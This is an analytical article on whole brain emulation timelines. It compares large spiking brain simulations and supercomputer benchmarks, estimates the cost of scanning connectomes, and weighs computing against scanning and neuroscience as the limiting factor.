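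Some of these models are less like a human brain than their neuron counts suggest. Compass simulated TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was developing, on a Blue Gene/Q, the same type of computer as Sequoia. The simulation's 65 billion neurons had only about 250 synapses each, and Lu and colleagues compare the total number of synapses to that of a macaque's cortex. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, but with roughly 85 synapses each, they have only 6 trillion synapses in total.

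The 2013 simulation on the K computer had far fewer neurons, but each had 6,000 synapses. RIKEN (2013) announced that simulating one second took 40 minutes on 82,944 processors. *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes a slightly larger run on the same machine, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses.

The Fudan team's Digital Brain, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), was the first model in this list to reach the human number of neurons. It has 47.8 trillion synapses, at most about a quarter of the human number, which AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* puts at 180 to 320 trillion. The true share may be half that, because the averages the team gives for each brain region multiply out to only about 24 trillion connections. The team may have counted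 each connection twice, since the model has two types of excitatory synapse and two types of inhibitory synapse.

The mouse cortex simulation is much smaller but far more detailed. It models ion flows and voltages in many compartments of each tree-shaped neuron, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, which puts it near level 5. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that it ran about 32 times slower than real time. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model at the Allen Institute, told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain now look technically feasible. He also warned that running a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

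CerebroSim has the most synapses of any model in the table. Feng and colleagues ran it on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The main part of the simulation took about 49 minutes, but they don't report how much brain activity that covered, so the slowdown factor can't be calculated.

The largest network simulated in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 graphics chips of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. To study larger networks, the team had four processes each build their share of an imaginary full-size network and measured the memory this took. This method shows whether a network would fit in memory, but not how fast it would run. A network with the cerebral cortex's 20 billion neurons is only a projection in the paper, so Futurism was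 premature in reporting that the team had shown one could run on JUPITER, Europe's exascale machine.

### Did real-time simulation arrive with exascale?

The best measured result at human scale is from the Digital Brain, which ran 65 times slower than real time with its neurons firing 7 times a second on average. It ran 79 times slower at 15 spikes a second and 119 times slower at 30.

The Digital Brain advances in steps of one millisecond, the same interval that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed for level 4. Lu and colleagues found that, over one simulated second, steps this long changed the neurons' voltages by about 5% compared with steps a thousand times shorter, and that the error grew over time. The 2019 simulation on the K computer used steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Shorter steps would make the Digital Brain more accurate but slower.

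The Fudan computer was probably much slower than an exascale machine, so the factor of 65 doesn't apply directly to one. Its cards had 16 gigabytes of memory each, and data-centre cards with that much memory typically do about 7 teraflops. At that speed, the whole machine would have peaked at around 0.1 exaflops. An exaflops machine might be ten times faster, but simulating a realistic number of synapses would slow it down again.

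How much the model would slow down depends on how much of the computing time grows with the number of synapses. Raising the firing rate from 7 to 15 spikes a second adds only 14 seconds of computing. Extrapolating to a firing rate of zero leaves about 53 seconds, so most of the computing time at 7 spikes a second seems to go to work unrelated to spikes, such as updating every neuron and synchronizing the cards. If only the spike-related part grew with the number of synapses, an exaflops machine would run the model about 10 times slower than real time. If all of it grew, the model would run up to about 45 times slower than real time.

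The IBM team's 2009 estimate that simulating a human-scale cortex would need about an exaflops was too low for a similar reason. It used a slowdown of 83 times relative to real time, but the survey by Lu and colleagues lists a slowdown of 643 times for the same cat-scale model for each spike per second in the average firing rate. Scaling up from that figure gives about 50 exaflops if neurons average 7 spikes a second.

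### What one spike costs in memory traffic

The calculations for a spiking neuron are simple, but its connections are scattered all over the machine. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide each cycle of a simulation into four phases:

1. Update. Each processor advances the voltages of its own neurons and notes which ones fire.
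2. Collocate. It packs those spikes into buffers for sending.
3. Communicate. The processors exchange buffers.
4. Deliver. Each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds their strengths to the inputs of the target neurons.

Most of the scattered memory access happens during spike delivery. In the software that Kunkel and colleagues ran on the K computer, the record for one synapse of fixed strength takes 16 bytes. Two identify the target neuron, four hold the synapse's type and delay, eight hold its strength, and two are padding. To deliver a spike, the processor reads this record and the target's running total of inputs, adds the strength to the total, and writes the total back. If the total is stored at the same precision as the strength, it takes 8 bytes, so the processor moves 32 bytes to do one addition.

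LineShine can read about 0.07 bytes from its fast memory for each operation at peak speed. It could do more than 450 operations in the time it takes to move 32 bytes, so a program that only delivered spikes would run at about 0.2% of the machine's peak.

The real traffic is higher, because a processor fetches memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, even if it needs only 8. Target neurons are scattered through memory, so each update is likely to read one block and later write it back, which moves 128 bytes. The synapse record often needs a separate block, because a thread rarely holds more than one synapse from the same neuron. Kunkel and colleagues calculated that if a neuron's 10,000 synapses were spread over the K computer's 640,000 or so processing threads, 98.4% of threads would have none, and the rest would almost always have exactly one. With another 64 bytes for the synapse record,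 each delivery moves 192 bytes.

For a brain with 100 trillion synapses whose neurons fire 7 times a second, this comes to 1.3 × 10^17 bytes a second. LineShine's fast memory is rated at 1.8 × 10^17, which would be just enough. But the synapse records alone would fill 1.6 petabytes, slightly more than the machine's 1.45 petabytes of fast memory, so some would have to go in slower memory. Scattered reads also rarely reach the rated speed, because a processor spends much of its time waiting for one piece of data before it can use the next.

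Brain simulations run much faster when each processor core has its own fast memory beside it. Schöfmann and colleagues tested this on a standard benchmark, a model of one square millimetre of cortex with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. On four Graphcore chips, which are built this way, the model ran 22.7 times faster than real time. The best earlier results they list are 3.7 times faster than real time on a graphics card and 1.9 times on ordinary processors. Updating the neurons took the least time of the simulation's four phases.

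But the approach is hard to scale up. The benchmark needs at least four of these chips to fit in memory, so a simulation with 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million. Adding chips can also slow a simulation down. When the team used eight chips instead of four, the speed fell from 22.7 to at most 15.6 times real time.

Lower precision may help brain models mainly by saving memory. Schöfmann and colleagues found that 16-bit synapse strengths still gave accurate results. If fetching data limits a program's speed, halving the size of each number helps even when the arithmetic gets no faster.

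### Messages between processors

Spikes also have to travel between processors, and large computer networks send short messages inefficiently. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues note that network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's capacity.

The number of destinations makes this worse. CerebroSim runs as 295,000 processes, and each sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds to pass a message over one hop, so a process that sent 19,000 messages one after another would need about 20 milliseconds. A real-time simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps has a two-hundredth of that time for each step. Messages can overlap, so the actual delay is much shorter, but extra FLOPS do little to reduce it.

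Uneven wiring adds to the delay because processors must regularly wait for the slowest one. In the Fudan model, the region with the most outgoing connections has up to 35 times as many as the one with the fewest. LINPACK has no such imbalance, since its work divides into equal blocks.

### HPCG predicts simulation speed better than LINPACK

HPCG, short for High-Performance Conjugate Gradient, also solves linear equations, but most of the coefficients are zero and the program does only a few operations on each number it fetches. That makes it a closer match to a brain simulation. These are results from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), published in June:

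| Machine | LINPACK (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPCG as a share of LINPACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.0 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.4 | 1.0% |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.1 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.0 | 3.6% |

Two of the brain simulations have published speeds, so both benchmarks can be tested against them. CerebroSim ran at 24.4 petaflops on 81% of LineShine's nodes. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.3 petaflops on 145,728 nodes, 92% of Fugaku's total. The machines' HPCG scores, scaled to the number of nodes used, predict 17.9 and 14.7 petaflops, which are within about a factor of two of the published speeds. Their LINPACK scores, scaled the same way, predict 1,790 and 405 petaflops, which are 73 and 55 times the published speeds.

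HPCG also comes closer to explaining why real-time simulation didn't arrive in 2022. If level 4 needs 10^18 useful operations a second and the computer delivers only its HPCG speed, the slowdown factor is 71 on Frontier and 45 on LineShine, similar to the 65 that the Fudan team measured. The agreement is rough, partly because the roadmap's estimate doesn't allow for programs skipping the calculations for inactive synapses.

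From Frontier to LineShine, speed rose by almost the same proportion on LINPACK (62%) and HPCG (57%), so HPCG gives little reason to think that data-heavy computing has slowed much more than LINPACK since Frontier. The difference is larger when measured from Fugaku, which is unusually good at HPCG. LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK but only 1.4 times as fast on HPCG. Counting from November 2021, when Fugaku last led the TOP500, those gains are equivalent to tenfold growth every 6.6 years on LINPACK and every 33 years on HPCG. A brain project that moved from Fugaku to an exascale machine would therefore gain much less than the LINPACK scores suggest.

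The mouse cortex model can also be used to check the roadmap's requirement for level 5. Running it in real time would take about 32 times 7.3 petaflops, or 0.23 exaflops of useful arithmetic. Scaling up to a human brain gives 2 × 10^21 FLOPS by number of neurons, or 9 × 10^21 by number of synapses, using the roadmap's count of 10^15. The roadmap's figure of 10^22 is roughly consistent with these estimates. However, a machine as inefficient at this work as Fugaku would need a LINPACK score of between 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 to reach them. A model with the roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron could need more.

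AI Impacts proposed another way to compare computers with brains, using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed link and estimated that the human brain performs at 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. Sequoia held the record in November 2014 with about 23 trillion TEPS. By this estimate, computers were already somewhere between about as fast as a brain and 28 times slower.

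That comparison was also too optimistic. With its neurons firing 7 times a second, the Fudan simulation delivered about 5 trillion spikes to synapses per second of computing, roughly a fifth of Sequoia's benchmark speed nine years earlier. Unlike the benchmark, which searches a fixed network, a simulation has to update its neurons and synchronise its processors at every time step.

### How much has better software helped?

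Simulation software has improved a lot, and much of the improvement has been in fitting larger brains into memory. In *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (2012), Helias and colleagues reported that NEST, a widely used simulation program, could handle 10^8 neurons and 10^12 synapses on the K computer. NEST used 48 bytes for each synapse, plus 136 bytes of supporting data when a neuron had only one synapse on a processor.

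Kunkel and colleagues cut the memory for each synapse to 16 bytes if it is fixed, or 24 if it can learn, with 8 bytes of supporting data. With the same number of processes, the largest possible network grew fivefold. Speed improved less, and in 10,000 core-hours (one processor core running for 10,000 hours, or the equivalent), the new version could simulate one second of activity in 150 million neurons, up from 70 million.

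That version still sent every spike to every processor, even though the great majority did not use it. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018) describes a design that instead packs spikes into separate buffers and routes them between processes. This change matters more on larger machines, where a neuron connects to a smaller share of the processors.

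Two of the simulations ran on the K computer, so their programs can be compared on nearly the same hardware. The 2019 cortical sheet had 2.2 times as many synapses as the network run by Kunkel and colleagues and ran 7.7 times faster, on fewer processors. This combined 17-fold improvement took about six years, while hardware growth at the rate since 2013 would take nearly nine years to match it. Some of the improvement came from an easier problem. The earlier network had random connections, while the 2019 model connected neurons according to distance, so more of the spikes could stay on nearby processors.

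Newer programs show smaller gains in speed:

- CerebroSim bundles messages that are going the same way. It also uses the natural delay before a spike reaches its target to send data early. These changes make the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it is with standard communication software.
- The Fudan team rearranged neurons among its graphics cards, which cut the heaviest traffic between cards by up to half.
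- Golosio and colleagues reduced the time to set up a model of 32 areas of macaque cortex from 686 seconds to 56. The time to run it barely changed, with the slowdown factor falling from 16 to 15.

Schöfmann and colleagues conclude that speed gains on their standard benchmark have largely followed hardware improvements, except on specially programmed chips. So software progress doesn't seem fast enough to rely on as a replacement for the old TOP500 trend.

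Better software has offset only part of the slowdown. In June 2026 the fastest supercomputer was 34 times slower than the old trend implied. Even if the entire 17-fold gain on the K computer counted, a twofold shortfall would remain. The roadmap's dates left out software progress, however, so any gain moves them earlier.

### None of the models copies an individual brain

All of these models are brain simulations, not emulations. The Digital Brain comes closest to representing one person, because the team based it on MRI scans of one of the paper's authors. But each voxel in the scans is a cube 3 millimetres across, and a voxel in the cortex holds about 830,000 neurons. The scans give estimates of how strongly voxels connect to each other, and the program draws the individual connections at random.

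The team also fitted a smaller version of the model, with 200 million neurons, to the author's measured brain activity. Neurons of the same type in the same voxel shared one distribution of synapse strengths. The model's average correlation with the scanner's signals was 0.93 at rest and 0.52 during a task in which the author rated what he saw. These results show that the model can reproduce activity averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons. They provide little evidence about whether its individual neurons behave like the author's, and many different wirings could give the same averages.

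Models called "human" often represent small samples of tissue. EBRAINS's *Spiking neural networks reach a new level* describes a model of a human cerebral hemisphere with 3.5 million neurons, whereas a real one has billions. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that supercomputers can now simulate "simplified mammalian scale brains", but that human emulation is still a few decades away.

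An emulation would be harder to run than a simulation of the same size, because some of the best shortcuts wouldn't work with measured wiring. CerebroSim can recreate its synapses from a formula whenever it needs them, because they are random and never change. In tests, this reduced memory use to 22% of the original amount. An emulation would have to store the measured properties of every synapse and update them as the brain learned. At the 24 bytes that NEST uses for a synapse that can learn, 100 trillion synapses would take 2.4 petabytes. LineShine has room for that, but not in its fast memory, so an emulation would probably run even more slowly than the simulations that are already slower than real time.

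## Is computing power what decides the date?

Computing power decides the date only if the computer is the last thing to arrive. An emulation also needs a scan of a whole brain, and enough knowledge of neurons to turn the scan into a working model. Nobody can run one until all three are ready, so

emulation date = the latest of the computing date, the scanning date and the modelling date.

Emulation needs a finished scan, a finished modelling method and a fast enough computer, so slower supercomputer growth delays it only by the extra time between having the first two and having the computer. For a level 5 model, slower growth pushes back the computing date by about 18 years. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes the date moves from 2035 to 2053. The table shows the resulting emulation dates for some invented scanning and modelling dates.

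| Scan ready | Modelling ready | Emulation, old trend | Emulation, slower growth | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2033 | 2035 | 2053 | 18 |
| 2040 | 2045 | 2045 | 2053 | 8 |
| 2050 | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 | 0 |

In the first row, computing power is the last requirement to be met on either trend, so slower growth delays emulation by as long as it delays the computer. In the bottom row, neuroscientists are still working on the model in 2060, years after the computer is ready on either trend, so slower growth doesn't change the date.

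The three dates aren't fully independent, because tracing neurons through microscope images takes a lot of computing. One team used thousands of Google's AI chips to process a cubic millimetre of human cortex. But AI chips have improved faster than the machines on the TOP500, so the slowdown on that list probably hasn't delayed scanning much.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg used the latest-of-three rule to turn guesses about each condition into a range of dates. The method is called Monte Carlo: a program draws every uncertain quantity at random, works out the result, and repeats this many times. Each of the 100,000 scenarios went as follows:

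1. Draw the level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5, with a spread of about one level. This sets the computing requirement.
2. Draw a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a random sample of historical data on computing per dollar and fit an S-shaped curve to it. The computing date is when the budget first buys enough.
4. Draw a date within the next 30 years for the start of serious work on scanning.
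5. Add the time that scanning takes, from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg chose a decade by analogy with the effort to sequence the human genome.
6. Add the time that neuroscience takes, counted from the same start but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
7. Take the latest of the three dates.

In the main version, computing was the last to arrive in 56% of the successful scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg also ran the model with an older set of price data, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus, and with a plain exponential instead of the S-curve.

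| Version | Median date | Middle half | Computing last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last | Computing never sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | nearly always | rarely | rarely | 0% |

Computing is the obstacle about as often with the Nordhaus data as in the main version, if we count the scenarios that fail because computers never become good enough. Its share is then about 67% with the Nordhaus data and 65% in the main version. Computing seems to matter much less with the Nordhaus data in the shares for what came last because those cover only the scenarios that succeed, and half of the Nordhaus scenarios fail for lack of good enough computers.

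The low share for scanning mostly reflects the inputs. If start dates are spread evenly over the 30 years, scanning is ready in about 2041 on average, and it can come last only if neuroscience, which starts at the same time, goes faster. Sandberg called the shares "highly model-dependent" and described the exercise as little more than a combination of his own guesses.

### How the hardware assumption has held up

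The S-curve levels off because physics limits computation. One limit Sandberg cites is Landauer's, under which erasing a bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. In many of the model's scenarios, energy efficiency reaches this limit by about 2050. Computers could then become more efficient only by using reversible operations, which don't erase information.

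Even so, the fitted curves seem to overestimate how much computing power a dollar will buy in the long run. In the median scenario, one dollar buys 7.7 × 10^20 MIPS in 2100. If each instruction erased a single bit, that dollar's worth of hardware would give off more than two megawatts of heat. At the top of the 90% range, a dollar buys 3 × 10^46 MIPS. Sandberg quotes a physical limit of about 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of matter used as a computer, so the dollar would have to buy trillions of kilograms. Few emulations in the model arrive as late as 2100, but curves that end so high also tend to rise quickly before then.

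A rough comparison also suggests that actual progress has been slower than the roadmap projects. The roadmap's formula for ordinary computers gives about 29 megaflops per dollar in 2014. If one MIPS counts as one megaflops, reaching the median for 2100 from there requires a tenfold increase every 4.4 years on average, and faster growth before the curve flattens. Pilz and colleagues' data on leading AI supercomputers imply that performance per dollar has grown since 2019 at a rate of tenfold every eight years or slightly longer.

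Computing has probably become cheaper at about half the rate that Sandberg's median scenario assumed. The evidence is imperfect because the cost estimates are rough and the data begin after AI chips had already made a large one-time gain at low precision. If the estimate is right, an updated model would have later computing dates, and computing would be the last of the three requirements to be met more than 56% of the time, unless the scanning and modelling dates have slipped as well.

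### Scanning a whole brain

The projected dates for whole brain emulation have probably slipped somewhat. No whole mammalian brain has a connectome, a complete map of its neurons and the connections between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that only small animals have one, including the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the total, and current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 cells, and people had fully checked only 104 of them when the data came out.

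Checking has been the main expense. Software follows each neuron from image to image, but it sometimes splits one neuron in two or joins two together, and a person has to find and fix the mistakes. Checking a single mouse neuron can take 40 hours. The table gives some estimates for whole brains. The Wellcome Trust's figures and two others come from *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an essay by Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report. The last two come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose author worked with an AI model on the calculations.

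| Estimate | Brain | Time or equipment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Mouse | 20 electron microscopes for 5 years, up to 17 years in total | $200–300 million for imaging, $7–21 billion for checking |
| Schons | Mouse | About 5 years | About $100 million |
| Schons | Human | Not given | About $100 billion for the first, tens of billions for each later one |
| LessWrong post, electron microscopes | Human | 190,000 microscope-years | About $100 billion |
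| LessWrong post, expansion microscopy | Human | 16,000 microscope-years | About $4 billion |

Schons's much lower estimate for a mouse rests on three developments. The first is PATHFINDER, software Google released in 2025 that rejects implausible neuron shapes and reportedly lets people check about 80 times as much tissue per hour. The second is expansion microscopy, in which a swelling gel enlarges the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its connections. The expanded tissue can also carry dyes that mark particular proteins, whereas electron microscopes show shapes in grey. The third is a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, a kind of colour barcode that makes the neuron easier to trace.

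The human estimates are much weaker. Schons multiplied the mouse cost by a thousand. The $4 billion figure assumes that a tissue preparation method that gives fine enough detail can be combined with a fast enough microscope, but so far the fast microscope has worked only at coarser resolution. With the method as demonstrated, imaging a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

Data storage is also a problem, but a smaller one. Images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of storage worldwide in 2025. Compression has already reduced such images 128-fold without harming the tracing of neurons.

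Scanning a whole human brain by the early 2050s therefore looks possible, but it would need an industrial project that nobody has started. The American programme for mapping brain connections plans to have the infrastructure for a complete map of a mouse brain by 2033.

### From a scan to a working model

A model based on a wiring diagram and a simple rule for neurons correctly predicted many experimental results on how fruit flies feed and groom. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the model, which was built by Philip Shiu, one of their co-authors, and others. It has over 127,000 neurons and 50 million connections taken from the fly's connectome, and every neuron follows the same spiking rule. The team tuned only one number, the strength per synapse. They stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and adjusted this number until a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts responded at about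 80% of its maximum rate. They then compared the model's predictions with experiments, including some that switched neurons on or off in living flies. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct.

This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but it leaves out a lot. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated. It has no direct electrical connections between cells and treats chemicals such as dopamine only crudely. It covers two well-studied behaviours and can't learn or fly.

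Faster computers alone may not be enough for whole brain emulation, since computing speed is not what has held up emulation of the roundworm for forty years. The worm has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Schons estimates that a single chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet there is still no faithful emulation of the worm. Its neurons' properties are hard to measure, and the best recordings cover only about half of the neurons, for a few minutes, in worms that can't move.

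Wiring alone doesn't determine activity. Two neurons with the same connections can respond differently if their ion channels and receptors differ, and a model can produce the same overall behaviour with very different settings. Recording every neuron would help to determine the right settings, but this isn't possible for large brains. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) extrapolated from past progress and estimated that recording a whole mouse brain was twenty to a hundred years away. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording a whole human brain will remain impossible.

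One proposal is to learn how structure relates to function in small animals, then use that relation to predict how neurons in a larger brain behave from a scan alone. Some evidence suggests this could work. In mouse cortex, for instance, the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Researchers have also recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and people are still checking the traced neurons.

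Learning may be harder still. Synapses change over hours and days, but the microscopes that show them clearly require dead tissue, so researchers see each synapse only once. Feng and colleagues left such changes out of CerebroSim, their human-scale simulation, because there was too little evidence to set values for them. The LessWrong post suggests growing neurons in dishes and measuring how they change. It puts the cost at about $100 million for a million measurements or $5–10 billion for a hundred million, but nobody knows how many would be enough.

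### Dates that combine the conditions

Igarashi's 2025 projection, which extends trends in all three areas, gives dates of around 2034 for a simulated mouse brain and 2044 for a simulated marmoset brain. Computing could account for most of that ten-year gap. A marmoset's brain has nearly 12 times the volume of a mouse's, based on the storage that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for a scan. If computing needs grow with volume, the leading supercomputer would need nearly 8 years to become that much more powerful at its growth rate since 2013. The same calculation adds another 16 or 17 years to get from a marmoset to a human brain, which gives about 2060. Igarashi didn't give that date, and it applies to a simulation, which doesn't need a scan of one individual's connections.

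Schons expects a good model of a fly or a larval fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons describes these projections as optimistic and says the mouse could take 10 years longer and the human 20 to 50. The human budget is lower than Schons's estimate for the first human connectome at current prices, so it depends on scanning becoming several times cheaper.

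These dates are for a generic human brain assembled from many people's data. An emulation of a particular person would come later, if at all. The leading supercomputer should be fast enough for level 5 in about 2053, so the computer would probably be ready before the scanning and modelling, unless Schons's optimistic dates hold or the model needs more detail than level 5.

### The case that hardware is already good enough

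Schons says that computing speed does not limit emulation. Schons estimates that the simplest useful model of a mouse brain needs about 20 graphics chips, and that a similar model of a human brain needs about 20,000, with roughly 10 exaflops of speed and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The largest AI data centres have many times that number of chips.

The LessWrong post reaches a similar figure for a more detailed model with five compartments per neuron. Updating everything at every step would take 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPS, but skipping inactive synapses and using 16-bit numbers cuts this to 10^18 or less. Memory then becomes the limit. The post estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, and that the world's AI chips could run about 2,000 emulations in 2026.

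That range looks low. The post allows 3 to 5 petabytes for the state of the synapses, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most of the range is possible only if the data is compressed. The conclusion still holds with the higher chip counts, because Colossus 2 had an estimated 330,000 B300 chips in June 2026, which hold about 95 petabytes at 288 gigabytes each.

Fitting a model into memory is easier than running it quickly. The fastest human-scale simulation so far took at least 65 seconds of computing per second of brain activity, and Schons attributes the delay to chips waiting for each other's messages. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits for mammalian brains. But a first emulation could be slow. If somebody had a complete scan and a correct model at this level of detail, a 65-fold slowdown wouldn't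 prevent them from testing it.

Others in neuroscience have made the same point. *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?* argued in 2019 that large simulations had explained little because they lacked clear hypotheses and data to fix their parameters. Wang and Aimone (2024), in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, wrote that computers were close to human scale and asked whether the brain's complexity would now be a bigger problem than its size. Anton Arkhipov, who helped build the detailed mouse cortex model on Fugaku, told the Allen Institute that "the door is open" for much larger models given enough computing power. However, the experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of forecasts, listed computing alongside brain scanning as a constraint.

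### The case that molecules matter

All of these estimates assume that a model can leave most of the brain's chemistry out. If it has to track the concentrations of small molecules throughout the brain, as at level 6, the leading supercomputer won't be fast enough until about 2074. Adding proteins or the states of protein complexes moves the date into the 2080s. Somebody who expects scanning and modelling to be ready by 2050 would then have to wait decades for the computer. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to happen at all if it needs much more than this. (The paper puts the threshold at 10^27 MIPS and calls this roughly the protein level. The unit looks like a slip, since the roadmap's figure for proteins is 10^26 operations a second, not 10^33.)

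Chemistry probably matters, especially for learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that antidepressants change how people process emotions, that sedatives impair memory formation, and that changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects thinking. A model with slightly wrong learning rules might behave normally for minutes and then become less and less like the original person, much as somebody might change after years on a drug.

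However, even if building an emulation requires understanding the molecules, running it may not require simulating them all. Researchers could study the chemistry of a synapse once, in great detail, and summarise its effects in a rule that takes little computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the most detailed simulations to be useful in this way. Simulating a whole brain atom by atom isn't feasible anyway, because simulations of individual atoms cover a few microseconds at most, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close.

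The disagreement is about whether equations can summarize what molecules do in the brain, so that an emulation doesn't have to simulate each one. Ion channels are an encouraging precedent. The equations that Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952 reproduce a neuron's electrical spikes without tracking individual molecules, but nobody has equally good equations for learning that happens over days.

If emulation required molecular detail, scanning and modelling would also take longer. Expansion microscopy can currently distinguish about 20 proteins in one sample, with four to six in each round of imaging, and extra rounds multiply the cost. Neuroscientists would also have to learn what far more molecules do. So even then, sufficient computing power would arrive decades after the other two only if scanning and modelling went unusually well.

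The neuroscientists surveyed in *What are memories made of?* don't expect human emulation to arrive as soon as computers are powerful enough. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075, about when computers should be ready for level 6. These estimates are for a complete emulation, so they may already allow for slow computers. But the median respondent also gave only a 50% chance of a roundworm emulation by 2045, even though emulating the worm's few hundred neurons takes very little computing power.

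### How quickly emulations would spread

Whichever requirement is met last also affects what happens after the first emulation works. Sandberg measured this effect by how many emulations a million dollars' worth of computing could run at that point, because an emulation could start to compete with human workers at a price of roughly a million dollars.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the first emulation will use a whole budget of $1 million to $1 billion, so $1 million will buy between 0.001 and 1 emulations. Emulations will then spread gradually. Lowering the price from $1 billion to $1 million takes a thousandfold improvement, which would take about 13 years at the average rate in Sandberg's median scenario and about 25 years at the recent rate for AI supercomputers.

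If scanning is the last technology to be ready, computers will already be cheap, and the owners of the first good scan can run many copies of it at once. Sandberg expected that a few brains might then serve as templates for a large number of emulations. Schons's cost figures make this more likely, because each additional human connectome would cost tens of billions of dollars, far more than copying an existing emulation.

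If neuroscience comes last, emulation could become possible suddenly. The field might seem to make no progress for years, and then one discovery could make existing scans usable on existing computers. In the densest cluster of Sandberg's scenarios where scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars paid for fewer than a thousand emulations, but in extreme cases it paid for billions. Those extreme cases occur only if the brain turns out to be simple to model and the breakthrough comes very late.

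Even if slower computer growth doesn't change the date of the first emulation, it reduces the number of copies that could be run at that date. Suppose the scan and the model for a level 5 emulation are ready in 2073. On the old trend, the leading supercomputer would have been fast enough since the mid-2030s and could run tens of billions of copies by 2073. At the growth rate since 2013, it would have been fast enough for only 20 years and could run about 600 copies.
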